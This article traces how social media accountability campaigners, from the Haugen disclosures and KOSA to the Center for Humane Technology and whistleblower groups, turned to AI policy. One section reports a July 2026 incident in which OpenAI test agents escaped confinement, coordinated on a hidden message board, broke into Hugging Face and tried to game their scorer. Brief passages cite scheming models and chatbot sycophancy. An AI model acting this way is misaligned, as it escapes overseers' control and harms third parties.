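# How the social media accountability movement moved into AI policy

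## What the social media accountability movement was and what it wanted

The social media accountability movement is a loose network of people and groups, most of them American, who since about 2017 have tried to make social media companies answer for the harm their products do. It includes former tech employees, bereaved parents, children's charities, lawyers for whistleblowers and senators from both parties. They work through publicity, lawsuits and legislation. These campaigners formed their ideas about technology companies while fighting Facebook. Many turned to artificial intelligence from 2023, after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. By September 2026 some of their organisations were telling the US Senate that advanced AI poses catastrophic risks.

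### Four strands

The humane technology advocates had helped build the products they attacked. Early employees of Facebook and Google formed the Center for Humane Technology because they were alarmed by the effects of social networks and smartphones, according to the Benton Institute's *Early Facebook and Google Employees Form Coalition to Fight What They Built*. Its best-known figure was Tristan Harris, a former design ethicist at Google. In February 2018, the Center and Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, announced a joint campaign against digital addiction (Common Sense Media, *Common Sense Partners with the Center for Humane Technology*, 2018). Common Sense committed $7 million to the campaign and had another $50 million in donated media and airtime. Its chief executive, James Steyer, blamed business models that push companies to grab attention and data (Herold, *New Campaign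 to Pressure Silicon Valley on 'Tech Addiction' and Kids*, 2018).

Whistleblower-support organisations do more practical work. Whistleblower Aid, a legal nonprofit founded in 2017, gives employees who expose wrongdoing a lawyer at no cost, as well as mental health services, physical security and a media strategy, The Information reported. Libby Liu became its chief executive in spring 2021, and soon afterwards it took on Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, as a client.

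The children's online safety groups formed the broadest coalition. When two senators introduced a child safety bill in February 2022, *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING* (2022), from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office, listed endorsements from Common Sense Media, the American Psychological Association and the 5Rights Foundation, which wants digital services to be safe for children by design. Conservative groups such as the American Principles Project also endorsed the bill.

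The fourth strand wanted to change Section 230, the 1996 law under which online services are generally not liable as publishers of what others post. Some of its leading figures were senators. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, wanted to narrow the immunity where a platform's algorithms amplify illegal conduct. John Thune, a South Dakota Republican, and Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, proposed the PACT Act, which would have removed the protection for content that a court had found illegal. Their bill also called for exploring a federal programme for whistleblowers at tech companies, so the strands overlapped from early on.

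### The shared theory

The four strands shared one explanation of what had gone wrong, and the senators and Haugen gave almost all of it at a hearing on 5 October 2021. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Protecting Kids Online* (2023) contains the transcript.

A platform funded by advertising earns more when people use it longer, so it tries to increase engagement, meaning the time and attention users give it. Senator Amy Klobuchar put Facebook's advertising revenue at $51.58 per user in the United States and Canada in one quarter. To hold attention, Facebook used what Haugen called engagement-based ranking, in which software ordered posts by how likely they were to draw a click, comment or reshare. This ranking favored posts that provoked extreme reactions. Haugen testified that it could lead a teenager from healthy recipes to material promoting anorexia in a very short time.

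The movement also argued that Facebook knew about the harm. Senator Marsha Blackburn read out findings from the company's own research, in which 66 percent of teenage girls on Instagram and 40 percent of teenage boys reported comparing themselves unfavourably with others. According to Klobuchar, more than 13 percent of teenage girls said that Instagram had made their thoughts of suicide worse. Haugen said that five to six percent of 14-year-olds admitted both that they could not control their use and that it was damaging their health or schoolwork.

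Then the company hides what it knows. Blumenthal and Blackburn had written to Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, that August with questions about children's safety on Instagram, and Blumenthal complained that the answers were evasive and misleading. Finally, Section 230 shields the company from many of the lawsuits that might otherwise have forced it to disclose the facts or pay for the harm.

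Campaigners proposed three remedies. Disclosure would let outsiders see the harm, liability would make the company pay for it, and design rules would change the product itself. Campaigners disagreed about which mattered most. Haugen (2021), in *Statement of Frances Haugen*, put transparency first and wrote that changes to Section 230 would not be enough. She compared regulators who could not look inside Facebook to a transport department that could only watch cars go past on the highway. But when Thune questioned her at the hearing, she treated liability as important too. She thought Facebook would give up engagement-based ranking if Congress made it responsible for its ranking decisions.

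Antigone Davis, Facebook's head of safety, had told senators the week before that the research was "not a bombshell", and part of her case is worth considering. Most of the figures that the senators quoted came from young people describing their own feelings. Their answers show that many users felt worse and blamed Instagram, which is a good reason to investigate, but don't establish how much harm the product caused. Haugen's account of the anorexia material is stronger evidence on this point. She said that Facebook staff had recreated the path to it themselves and confirmed that the software led users there.

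Blumenthal said Facebook put profit above children's pain. Haugen was more careful about motive, replying that the company had never set out to build something destructive. She described an organisation in which growth teams worked apart from safety teams and regularly undid their work, so the harm could continue without anyone intending it.

### What Haugen disclosed, and why others copied it

Haugen joined Facebook in 2019 and worked on civic misinformation, then on counter-espionage. She decided she needed outside help when the company dissolved its Civic Integrity team after the 2020 election. EPIC's *Senate Committee Hears Testimony of Facebook Whistleblower* (2021) recounts that she left with tens of thousands of pages of internal documents, passed documents to the Wall Street Journal, and filed complaints with the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices what companies tell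 investors.

Teenagers' mental health drew most of the attention, but the disclosures also covered misinformation and Facebook's conduct after the 2020 election. By Haugen's recollection, Facebook spent about 87 percent of its budget for fighting misinformation on English, the language of about 9 percent of its users. She also told senators that the company had relaxed its safeguards after the election because it wanted to regain growth, and had to restore them during the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021.

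Little of the general charge against Facebook was new. In her later House testimony, *Written Testimony of Frances Haugen*, Haugen (2021) acknowledged that many experts had given the same warning and said that she was supplying the proof. Her documents shifted the argument from whether Facebook did harm to what its managers had known. Blumenthal, who had sued the tobacco companies as Connecticut's attorney general, compared the documents with the files showing that those companies had researched the danger of smoking and concealed it.

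The order and handling of the disclosures also mattered. The Information reported that Whistleblower Aid helped redact the documents and managed their release. The newspaper series came first, then Haugen's appearance on the television programme *60 Minutes*, then the Senate hearing, which the organisation helped arrange. A regulator had a complaint to examine, the press had documents, and senators had a witness whom both parties wanted to thank. Legislation followed within five months. Later campaigners could repeat the method if they found an insider with documents.

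### Duty of care and the Kids Online Safety Act

Senators Blackburn and Blumenthal introduced the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) on 16 February 2022, after press reports and five hearings of their subcommittee, according to *Blackburn & Blumenthal Introduce Comprehensive Kids' Online Safety Legislation* (2022), from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office. The bill's central provision would apply a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm, to the design of online platforms. A shopkeeper has a similar duty to customers who might slip on a wet floor. The law does not prescribe specific precautions, but courts can judge afterwards whether the shopkeeper's were reasonable.

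The bill's wording has become more specific over time. The first version would have required platforms to "act in the best interests" of minors, Tech Policy Press reported. The current Senate text would require them to take reasonable care to prevent and mitigate certain harms when creating and implementing "any design feature". The Congressional Research Service's *Kids Online Safety Act* (2026) lists these harms, which include sexual exploitation, eating disorders, suicidal behaviour, compulsive use, and clinically diagnosable anxiety and depression related to compulsive use.

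The Senate passed KOSA in 2024 by 91 votes to 3, in a package with a children's privacy bill, but it stalled in the House. Its sponsors reintroduced it on 14 May 2025 with a revision meant to stop governments from enforcing its duty of care on the basis of users' protected speech, as EDUCAUSE Review's *Senate Reintroduces Kids Online Safety Act* explains.

The House then passed a rival bill, the KIDS Act, on 29 June 2026 by 267 votes to 117 (SAN, *Parents get tools, critics see risks in House online safety bill*). It contains a version of KOSA without the duty of care. Platforms would instead have to maintain reasonable policies and procedures against four kinds of harm: severe threats of violence, sexual exploitation, the sale or use of drugs and similar products, and financial harm from deception. The list omits eating disorders, suicide and depression, the harms that Haugen's documents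 had made famous, so the House bill leaves out much of what the campaign wanted.

Three days before the House vote, Senators Blumenthal and Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, warned that courts might read the House bill as blocking the state claims on which lawsuits against social media companies depend, as Casper (2026) reported in *Democratic Senators Oppose 'Weak' House Kids Online Safety Act*. The Congressional Research Service, however, reads the text that passed as leaving state tort and product liability law in place and letting states protect minors more strongly.

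On 5 August the Senate Commerce Committee advanced its own version of the Kids Online Safety Act by voice vote. Blackburn told colleagues that the bill had 75 co-sponsors and called the House text "toothless", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Commerce Advances Kids' Online Safety Bills* (2026). Engadget's *Senate advances the latest Kids Online Safety Act out of committee* lists OpenAI, Apple, Microsoft, X and Snap among the bill's backers, even though it might be expected to worry them. Some of these companies contributed to the Senate's language.

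On 30 September Blumenthal asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that any senator can block. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected. He argued that platforms facing liability would take down lawful speech to protect themselves, so the duty of care would turn companies into content moderators under government direction. Biometric Update's *KOSA stalls in Senate as age assurance moves into online safety debate* reported that the American Civil Liberties Union opposes both bills on free speech grounds, and that Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat who voted for KOSA in committee, fears it could be used against LGBTQ+ young people. The risk to lawful speech is the most serious objection to KOSA. The bill refers to design features, but a feature that recommends posts about dieting is hard to separate from the posts, and a cautious company may remove both.

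On 3 November, 45 state and territorial attorneys general urged Congress to pass the Senate version of the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA). They had just reached a settlement with Meta, Facebook's owner, worth up to about $17 billion, but they wrote that one settlement could not protect children across a whole industry. They also cited the spread of AI products among children as a reason to act, according to Biometric Update's *45 attorneys general back KOSA as age verification question remains open*.

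By early December 2026, after almost five years and despite overwhelming votes in its favor, Congress had still not enacted KOSA, the movement's main federal bill. Democrats take control of both chambers in January (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). If the bill has not passed by then, it lapses and its sponsors would have to introduce it again.

### Frontier AI and loss of control

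The attorneys general were thinking of AI products that children use. The movement's newer allies worry mainly about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, which only a few companies build. Besides answering questions, these models can act as agents that write and run programs, use other software and pursue a task through many steps without a person directing each one.

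In this debate, catastrophic risk means the possibility that AI causes mass death or damage on a national or global scale. This could happen through misuse, such as a person using a model to help make a weapon, or through loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions in ways they cannot easily stop. An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 was a small, real case of loss of control, an idea that sounds like science fiction to many people when they first hear of it.

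OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. It designed the tests to keep the models off the internet, and ran them with fewer safeguards than its public products have. The agents got out anyway, communicated through unauthorised channels, and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and then into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that no person had told them to do so.

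Two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examined the agents' records at OpenAI's request. They counted about 1,200 agents on an improvised message board and 700 that joined the attack, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. The agents could already produce answers to the test without solving the problems properly. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked and trick it into accepting those answers. The attack did not help them, because OpenAI's scorer did not make the check they were trying to get around.

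The main intrusion ran from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face announced a breach on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its data was safe. OpenAI's monitoring did not raise an alarm until 19 July. On 20 July, OpenAI staff found that their own agents were responsible, and they said so publicly on 21 July.

One team at OpenAI had seen earlier signs in late May, when it found an agent using the message board and cases of forbidden internet access. The managers who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not understand what was happening. Their repairs happened to wipe the message board, but they restarted the tests, and by 8 July the agents had built another.

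The damage was limited. *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach 'warning shot' over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026) reported that the agents took four private code repositories from Hugging Face, and OpenAI said none of its customers' data was affected. Nobody was hurt, and OpenAI's staff could shut the tests down once they understood what was happening. The incident is therefore only partial evidence of catastrophic risk. It is better evidence of loss of control, because the agents restored their message board after the first repairs and then acted without their operators' knowledge for more than a week.

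The attack also doesn't fit well with the theory the movement had built around Facebook, which assumes a company that has studied the harm and kept the results to itself. OpenAI's leaders learned of the attack after its victim did, and then published a long report on it. A whistleblower with documents could not have exposed the break-in before anyone at the company noticed it, although someone on the team that saw the first signs in May might have raised the alarm before it happened.

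## Humane technology advocates: from the attention economy to the AI race

The Center for Humane Technology began to change the movement's theory in early 2023, more than three years before the Hugging Face break-in. Tristan Harris had spent a decade arguing that competition for people's attention made products addictive. He and his co-founder Aza Raskin now began warning that a race between AI companies was bringing products to the public before anyone had tested them properly.

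### From Time Well Spent to "The AI Dilemma"

In 2013 Harris, then at Google, wrote a presentation asking designers to minimise distraction and respect users' attention. The next year he gave a talk in Brussels on "Time Well Spent", an idea he had developed with James Williams and Joe Edelman. They wanted technology to serve what people value instead of maximising their screen time. Harris left Google at the end of 2015, and in 2018 he, Raskin and Randima Fernando founded the Center.

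Companies could adopt the slogan without changing much. Mark Zuckerberg used it in 2018 when he announced changes to Facebook, and Apple introduced tools that year for tracking screen time. In 2021, Haugen said Facebook still ranked posts by engagement. The Center had more success with the public. Its founders appeared in *The Social Dilemma*, a 2020 Netflix documentary about the harm social media does, and 38 million households watched it in its first month.

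The Center turned to AI soon after ChatGPT appeared. On the podcast Making Sense, Harris recalled that he and Raskin interviewed about 100 people working in AI in January 2023. They turned what they heard into a talk for leaders in New York, Washington and San Francisco, and released it publicly on 24 March as *The AI Dilemma* (Center for Humane Technology, 2023). By 11 May it had more than 1.6 million views on YouTube, according to *AI Myths and Misconceptions* (Center for Humane Technology, 2023).

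Harris and Raskin called social media humanity's "first contact" with AI, and said humanity had lost. They called large language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, the second contact, and thought people were about to repeat the same mistakes.

### Competing for attention and competing for capability

In its argument about social media, the Center adds competition to the movement's point about advertising. People have only so many hours, so a platform that doesn't try to hold their attention loses them to one that does. Designers therefore add features that keep people there, such as notifications and unpredictable rewards, which Harris compared to a slot machine. Competition is the most important part of the argument because it explains why a well-meaning company can't simply stop using these features.

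In the argument about AI, companies compete for capability. The company with the best model gains customers, investment and influence, so when one company releases a model, its rivals feel they must release theirs. In *Video Link*, a transcript of a 2023 interview with Lester Holt of NBC, Harris compares the launch of ChatGPT to a starting gun. The competing companies lack time for careful testing, so they release models before they understand what the models can do, and customers or criminals discover the other capabilities. Harris called this a "race to recklessness". He and Raskin also said that, as a general rule, a technology that confers power starts a race, and the race ends in tragedy unless the competitors coordinate.

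In both the attention economy and the AI race, companies respond sensibly to their rivals and together produce a result that few of them want. An addictive feed does harm when it works as its designers planned, so leaked documents can expose the harm. But a hastily released model does harm when it behaves in ways its makers did not foresee, and someone has to test the model to find a fault that nobody has noticed.

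The Center's evidence for haste in 2023 was thin. It pointed out that companies had added chatbots to services that children use, such as Snapchat, but hurrying to add a feature is different from hurrying to build a more capable model.

### Attention, attachment and control

Companion chatbots, which people use as friends, partners or confidants, gave the campaign a subject between addictive feeds and dangerous models. The film director Daniel Kwan saw early on what was new about them, telling his friend Ted Tremper that social media companies had raced to the bottom of the brain stem and that AI companies would run a "race to intimacy". Tremper recalled the conversation in Center for Humane Technology's *A Conversation with the Team Behind "The AI Doc"*.

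A social media feed holds people's attention with other people's posts, while a companion chatbot can hold it by seeming to care about them. Sycophancy, a chatbot's trained tendency to agree with and flatter its user, makes this easier because the user can confide in the chatbot and rarely hear an objection.

Harris later added loss of control to the same case. In a conversation published by the Center for Humane Technology, he told his colleague Daniel Barcay that campaigners now had "the receipts", and listed job losses and suicides that he blamed on chatbots from Character.AI and OpenAI. Barcay also cited research by the AI company Anthropic on models that scheme and deceive.

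Addressing teenagers' attachment to chatbots and deception by AI models together broadens the campaign, but they are different problems. A teenager who becomes attached to a chatbot has been harmed by a product somebody designed and sold to them, much as Instagram's users were. A model that deceives its testers could harm people who have never used it, and stricter rules for children's products would not address that risk.

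By 2026, the new framing had spread to Prince Harry's speeches. At the Clinton Global Initiative in New York in 2024, he spoke about the dangers of social media and criticised the heads of "dangerously powerful" companies. He returned in September 2026 to talk about AI. "It doesn't just want your attention, it wants your attachment," he said, according to Scripps News, and he called AI "the ultimate sycophant". He then said that even the people building these systems were warning of what happens if capability outruns safety, and he called for AI development to slow down.

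Harry may not have taken any of this from the Center, since many people were making similar arguments by then. His remedy also didn't match most of his examples, which is a common problem in this kind of campaigning. Most of the examples concerned children and chatbots, but he proposed slowing AI development as a whole. Today's companion chatbots would stay on sale during a pause in building new models. A law making them safe for children would also do little to slow development.

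### Three principles from social media reform

The Center had a policy programme for AI within two months of releasing its talk. On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified to a Senate subcommittee, and Senator Blumenthal opened the hearing by saying that Congress had "failed to meet the moment on social media". Nine days later Camille Carlton, who worked on policy at the Center, and Jamie Neikrie, of the political reform group Issue One, proposed three principles. In *To Move Forward with AI, Look to the Fight for Social Media Reform* (2023), they told legislators to focus on design, to reduce the gap between what companies know and what outsiders know, and to address the business model. All three principles suit a companion chatbot better than an unreleased frontier model.

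Carlton and Neikrie thought that laws about a product's design work better than laws about content or outcomes, because design laws prevent harm before it happens. Their models were KOSA and California's Age Appropriate Design Code, which aim to make products safe and private by default. The maker of a companion chatbot decides whether it claims to have feelings, whether it pleads with users who want to leave, and what it does when a user mentions suicide. Legislators could write rules for each of these design choices.

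An unreleased frontier model has no users for such rules to protect. The design decisions that matter are how the company trains the model, what tools the model can use and how securely the company confines it during tests. KOSA's duty of care protects minors who use a platform, whereas a law for frontier models would have to regulate development inside the laboratory and protect everyone outside it. "Design" is also a less exact term for these models, because developers do not choose all of a model's abilities. Carlton and Neikrie noted that models pick up abilities in training that their developers may not know about.

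The advocates pointed to the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, a bill to give independent researchers access to data from social media platforms. They wanted something similar for AI, including access to training data and freedom to test the models. Researchers could then check a companion chatbot's conversation records and the company's own studies for signs that users had become dependent on it. Privacy would be harder to protect than with public posts, because people tell these chatbots things they would tell nobody else.

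Outsiders may not even know that an unreleased model exists. Seeing the company's files would not be enough, since OpenAI itself did not know in early July 2026 what its agents were doing. Independent researchers would also need to run tests and watch the results. OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research only after the attack.

To fix the business model, they proposed limiting the data that companies may collect and imposing a duty of care, so that companies answer not only to their shareholders. The maker of a companion chatbot might then have less use for its customers' secrets, and would have to pay if it encouraged dependence and someone came to harm. Neither measure does much to reduce the reward for building the most capable model first. A duty of care could make rushing more expensive, but only if the company expects to be sued and to be able to pay the damages, which in a catastrophe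 could far exceed what any company owns.

The article also shows that the Center's thinking was still divided in 2023. Carlton and Neikrie wrote that "AI does not act on its own" and worried about people misusing it, while Harris and Raskin were already warning that people could lose control of it.

### *The AI Doc* and the Human Movement

The Center had long wanted a film that would do for AI what *The Day After*, a 1983 television drama about nuclear war, had done for nuclear weapons. More than 100 million people watched it in one night. President Reagan wrote that it left him greatly depressed, and four years later he signed a disarmament treaty with the Soviet Union. Harris conceded *The Day After* had not been a "magic bullet", but he thought it had nudged the world in a better direction.

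*The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist* opened in American cinemas on 27 March 2026. Kwan and Jonathan Wang, who had made *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, produced it with Tremper after Harris and Raskin approached them. Harris and Raskin also appear in the film, which follows one of its directors, Daniel Roher, who is about to become a father and wants to know what sort of world his child will live in. He hears how AI might kill everyone, then looks for reasons to hope. He then questions three of the five chief executives the film-makers wanted to interview, but they do not reassure him.

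The team interviewed more than 40 people on camera, including optimists and critics of AI's present harms. Kwan saw a difficulty with the comparison to *The Day After*, because nuclear war has one basic worst case that a film can show, while AI has many. Viewers may therefore leave alarmed without agreeing about what to prevent.

Alongside the film, the Center promoted the Human Movement, a campaign for ordinary people who want a say in how companies build AI. That same week, juries in California and New Mexico found against Meta and Google. Raskin had testified in one of the trials. Center for Humane Technology's *"The AI Doc" Opens Friday* presented the verdicts as part of the same movement and as proof that people could still change the direction of technology.

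The Human Movement shares seven principles with the Center's policy plan, the AI Roadmap, and Center for Humane Technology's *The AI Doc* lists them:

- Companies should build AI safely and transparently, and test it before it reaches the public.
- They owe the public a duty of care.
- Design should put human well-being first, and AI should not mimic humanity.
- AI should not automate away meaningful work and human dignity.
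- Innovation should not cost people their rights, and companies should not harvest their data and attention.
- Countries should agree on limits.
- Society should share power over AI, so that a few companies or governments do not decide its future.

The principles draw heavily on the social media campaigns. But the duty of care now covers the whole public rather than just children, and the call for international limits goes well beyond anything in Time Well Spent. The allies listed on the same page range from Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, to the Center for AI Safety. The principles include little about enforcement. For example, a builder who must prove that a product is safe needs to know what would count as proof, and researchers have not settled that for frontier models.

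### "Half of AI researchers"

In the best-known line of "The AI Dilemma", Harris and Raskin said that half of AI researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance that humans would go extinct because they could not control AI. They asked the audience to imagine boarding an aeroplane when half the engineers who built it gave it a 10 percent chance of crashing.

The number came from the *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. The group contacted about 4,271 researchers who had published at two leading conferences, and 738 (17 percent) replied. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports that only 162 of them answered the question about control. Their median answer was 10 percent, so at least half of them answered 10 percent or more.

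Besides extinction, the question also covered "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", which might leave many people alive. Another group of respondents estimated the probability of the same outcomes from any advance in AI, whether or not people lost control of it. That probability should be at least as high, but their median estimate was only 5 percent. AI Impacts suggested that the difference might be due to chance, or that the more vivid question had led people to give higher answers.

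Soon after the talk, the journalist Kara Swisher pointed out to Harris that the source was a single question with about 150 responses. "Don't trust one survey," he replied, according to The Daily Beast's *The Social Media Panicmongers Have Pivoted to AI* (2023). The article criticized him for nevertheless co-writing a New York Times piece that relied on the same survey, and noted that only 3 percent of the researchers contacted had answered the question.

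This last point is misleading. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace, who leads the survey, explained that her team shows most questions to randomly chosen groups, so few people answered this one because few saw it. In the 2023 survey, an average of 96 percent of those who saw a question answered it. She also did not find that worried researchers had skewed the result by replying in greater numbers. Respondents who had hardly thought about the subject gave the same median risk, 5 percent, as everyone else.

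The Center overstated how many researchers stood behind its claim, but the larger 2023 survey supported its number. Grace and her colleagues received replies from 2,778 researchers who had published at six venues, about 15 percent of those they contacted. This time 661 people answered the question about control, and 51 percent put the risk at 10 percent or more. On a broader question about the long-run effects of advanced AI, 38 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance to an extremely bad outcome such as extinction, down from 48 percent in 2022.

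A University College London survey gives a different impression of the profession. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analysed answers that 4,260 researchers gave in mid-2024. Only 3 percent named existential risk as their biggest worry about AI, and a further 4 percent named alignment and control. Malicious use, other misuse, misinformation and jobs all came up more often than existential risk. About 4 percent of the invited researchers responded, a lower rate than in Grace's survey.

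The two results can both be true. Someone may think extinction has a 10 percent chance and still worry more about misinformation, which is already here. O'Donovan and his colleagues object to asking researchers for such probabilities at all, because doing so treats them as forecasters and hides how uncertain they are. Grace and her colleagues partly agree. They warn that AI experts are not forecasting experts, and cite a 2022 study in which people with good forecasting records gave a median chance of 0.38 percent that AI would cause extinction by 2100.

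The aeroplane comparison is therefore too strong. Engineers can inspect an aircraft and know how often similar ones have crashed, while the researchers were guessing about machines that did not exist. Raskin was more careful when Holt asked for his own view of the estimate. *Video Link* records his answer as "I don't know!" The survey is good evidence that concern about extinction is widespread among AI researchers, but it does not reliably show how likely extinction is.

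The comparison has lasted anyway. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (September 2026) imagined Boeing's head of safety announcing a 10 percent chance of catastrophe before take-off. It also explained that inside an AI lab, the same figure can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty.

### Hype and fear

Some critics think extinction warnings help the industry, because a product that might end the world must be very powerful, and investors and customers may want it more. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook* accused Altman of using the apocalypse as marketing, and accused Harris of something worse, making panic itself his product. The linguist Emily Bender, a prominent critic of the industry, has called talk of extinction a distraction from real harms such as discrimination, surveillance and the exploitation of workers. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic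 Risks*, Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who took part in one of Grace's surveys and regretted it, said that vague ideas about extinction served as a "smokescreen". Many of their colleagues also worry about hype. In the London survey, 5 percent named it as their greatest concern about AI, more than named existential risk.

The charge of distraction was fair when applied to "The AI Dilemma", since the Center's summary described cheating on homework and stealing artists' work as "just small examples" of what was coming. It is less fair when applied to the Center's current programme, which covers work, data and the concentration of power. The claim that warnings help companies sell AI is plausible but harder to judge, because the same warnings also give legislators a reason to regulate. Tremper partly agreed with the claim when he discussed the film, saying that the chief executives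 who warn of catastrophe are "of course" hyping AI for their own reasons.

Other critics say the Center uses the emotional methods it condemns in social media. The Daily Beast called Harris and Raskin "science populists", storytellers who build alarming tales around a few facts. It noted that they opened their talk by comparing AI with nuclear weapons. Steven Levy of WIRED wrote that it is hard to think clearly about AI when someone presents it as the apocalypse.

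Raskin has been open about wanting an emotional effect. Introducing *The AI Doc*, he said the world needed a moment in which "all mammals feel the same thing at the same time". He defended the film as fair to optimists and not heavy-handed about what viewers should believe. A documentary also differs from a social media feed, because people choose to watch it, know that it has a point of view and can leave after 100 minutes, while Facebook's software picked each user's posts by what had provoked a reaction. This difference answers the charge of hypocrisy better than it answers Levy, because frightened people may support whatever remedy they hear first, and the Center is asking them to choose between complicated ones.

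### Companies that sell subscriptions

The Center built its original argument on advertising, but many AI companies sell subscriptions. A company that charges a fixed monthly fee earns the same from light and heavy users, but heavy users cost it more in computing. If advertising were the whole problem, such a company would want its customers to use its product less.

But subscribers can cancel, and people who feel close to a chatbot are less likely to. Subscriptions therefore reward companies for fostering attachment, even if they don't reward long hours of use. In an early example described by Carlton and Neikrie, Snapchat put its chatbot, My AI, at the top of the "friends" list for subscribers to its paid service, Snapchat+. Within days, they wrote, My AI was giving dangerous advice to young teenagers. A company that mostly sells coding tools to businesses gains little from making anyone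 fond of its model, but for companion chatbots the argument holds up well even without advertising.

The attention economy doesn't explain the race to build frontier models. A company could want the most capable model for profit, prestige or national advantage, and would have reason to hurry however it charged its customers. The race argument is weak too, because almost any failure can look like haste afterwards. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, when they had no customer's attention to capture. The managers who had restarted the tests a few days earlier may have been in a hurry, or they may have thought they had fixed the security problem.

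The two arguments also lead to different remedies. A court or legislature can make one company change an addictive design, and that company's users benefit even if its rivals keep theirs. But in a race for capability, a company that slows down alone falls behind while the others continue. If Harris is right about the race, rules have to bind all the leading developers, including those in other countries.

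The movement's old accusation that companies hide the dangers of their products fits the AI race less well. When Harris appeared on the podcast *The Diary of a CEO* in November 2025, the introduction accused AI executives of privately accepting serious extinction risks while publicly promising only abundance (The Singju Post, 2025). Tremper, who helped interview the executives, said nearly the opposite, that unlike the makers of asbestos or leaded petrol, they are on record that their product could cause a catastrophe. Later events support Tremper. In September 2026 Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on alignment (making AI act as people intend), joined the company's board. He wrote publicly that if people build superintelligence without better alignment, he expects them to lose control of it permanently, and that most people could die.

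A leaked memo in which an executive admits the danger would therefore add little. Outsiders still often depend on insiders for details, such as what a company's tests found, which safeguards failed and whether managers ignored a warning.

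## Whistleblower support: from Facebook employees to AI lab employees

An employee who wants to describe a failed safeguard at an AI lab can now get much the same help that Whistleblower Aid gave Haugen in 2021. Some of it comes from people who previously supported whistleblowers at other technology companies. Legal protections have developed more slowly. Haugen could claim that Facebook had misled its investors, but an AI lab employee may see a serious danger that doesn't involve breaking the law, and may have no protection if the lab fires her for reporting it.

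### What a support organisation does

Whistleblower support starts with confidential legal advice, preferably before the employee has complained to anyone. The AI Whistleblower Initiative's *Get help with your legal fees* warns that even raising a concern inside the company may lead to retaliation. Lawyer and client can speak freely because courts generally cannot make them reveal their conversations, and the lawyer can bring in a technical expert under the same protection. Such an expert is useful in AI cases, where an employee may not know whether an odd test result is dangerous. The defence funds in the guide do not support disclosures of material obtained by hacking or deception.

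Next, whistleblowers decide whether to take the information to a regulator, to Congress or to the press. Haugen used all three. *Nonprofit connects tech whistleblowers to improve AI oversight* (Jones, 2025) describes how lawyers at Psst, a nonprofit for tech and government workers, recommend a recipient based on what the employee wants, which is often to stay anonymous and keep the job. The choice can also bring in money, because the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and several other federal programmes pay whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of what the government recovers.

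Staying secure has become harder for whistleblowers since Haugen's time. She photographed Facebook's documents and uploaded them to Google Drive. In GIJN's *New Tools to Reduce the Risks for Whistleblowers*, the Harvard technologist Latanya Sweeney remarked that this involved a lot of trust in Google. Mark MacGann, a former Uber executive, took two suitcases of hard drives, phones and papers to a Geneva hotel in January 2022 to meet a Guardian reporter. He thinks nobody could do that now, because employers watch their staff so closely. Psst tells people never to contact it from a work device and to think carefully before using a company's HR hotline.

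Whistleblowers who go public also need to prepare for the press, as Haugen did with Whistleblower Aid's help. Psst co-founder Amber Scorah, a former ghostwriter, helps people tell their stories.

After speaking out, whistleblowers most need money and care. According to AIWI's guide, legal fees in a retaliation case commonly run from $20,000 to $200,000, and whistleblowers' incomes fall by 7 to 10 percent on average. Jones cites Dutch research in which most whistleblowers suffered severe anxiety, depression or other mental health problems. Psst and The Signals Network, a support group dating from 2017, can pay for therapy, security, living expenses and help with a new career. LASST, a legal group whose fund is specifically for AI safety cases, covers only legal costs.

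### The people who moved across

Jennifer Gibson was legal director of The Signals Network before she co-founded Psst in 2024. According to AIWI's *Psst*, the organization's board consists of a Boeing whistleblower, an Uber whistleblower and a veteran whistleblowing attorney. Psst's small staff work on old and new technology together. In their first case, they helped Holly Alpine, a former Microsoft employee, expose the company's contracts to supply AI to oil companies. They also advised Attaullah Baig, WhatsApp's former head of security, and found him a lawyer for his suit accusing Meta of ignoring security flaws.

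The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), which Karl Koch founded in Berlin, is newer and deals only with AI. It directs employees to vetted lawyers and funds, studies whistleblower law, and presses companies to publish their internal policies. When it asked companies to do so in 2025, one replied with a cease-and-desist letter. Koch declined to name the company in Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* because he was still trying to work with it.

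Many of the politicians and campaigners who worked on social media also support protections for AI whistleblowers. Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. His co-sponsors included Blackburn and Schatz, who had both sponsored social media bills. Senator Chris Coons's office (2025) linked the bill to the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, Coons's attempt to open social media companies to researchers. Grassley's office announced a letter of support from 22 groups, including the Center for Humane Technology, Psst and The Signals Network. Grassley also continued to work on social media. In July 2026 he wrote to Meta about retaliation against whistleblowers, including people who had told the Senate that the company buried research on child safety.

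### A safe that waits for colleagues

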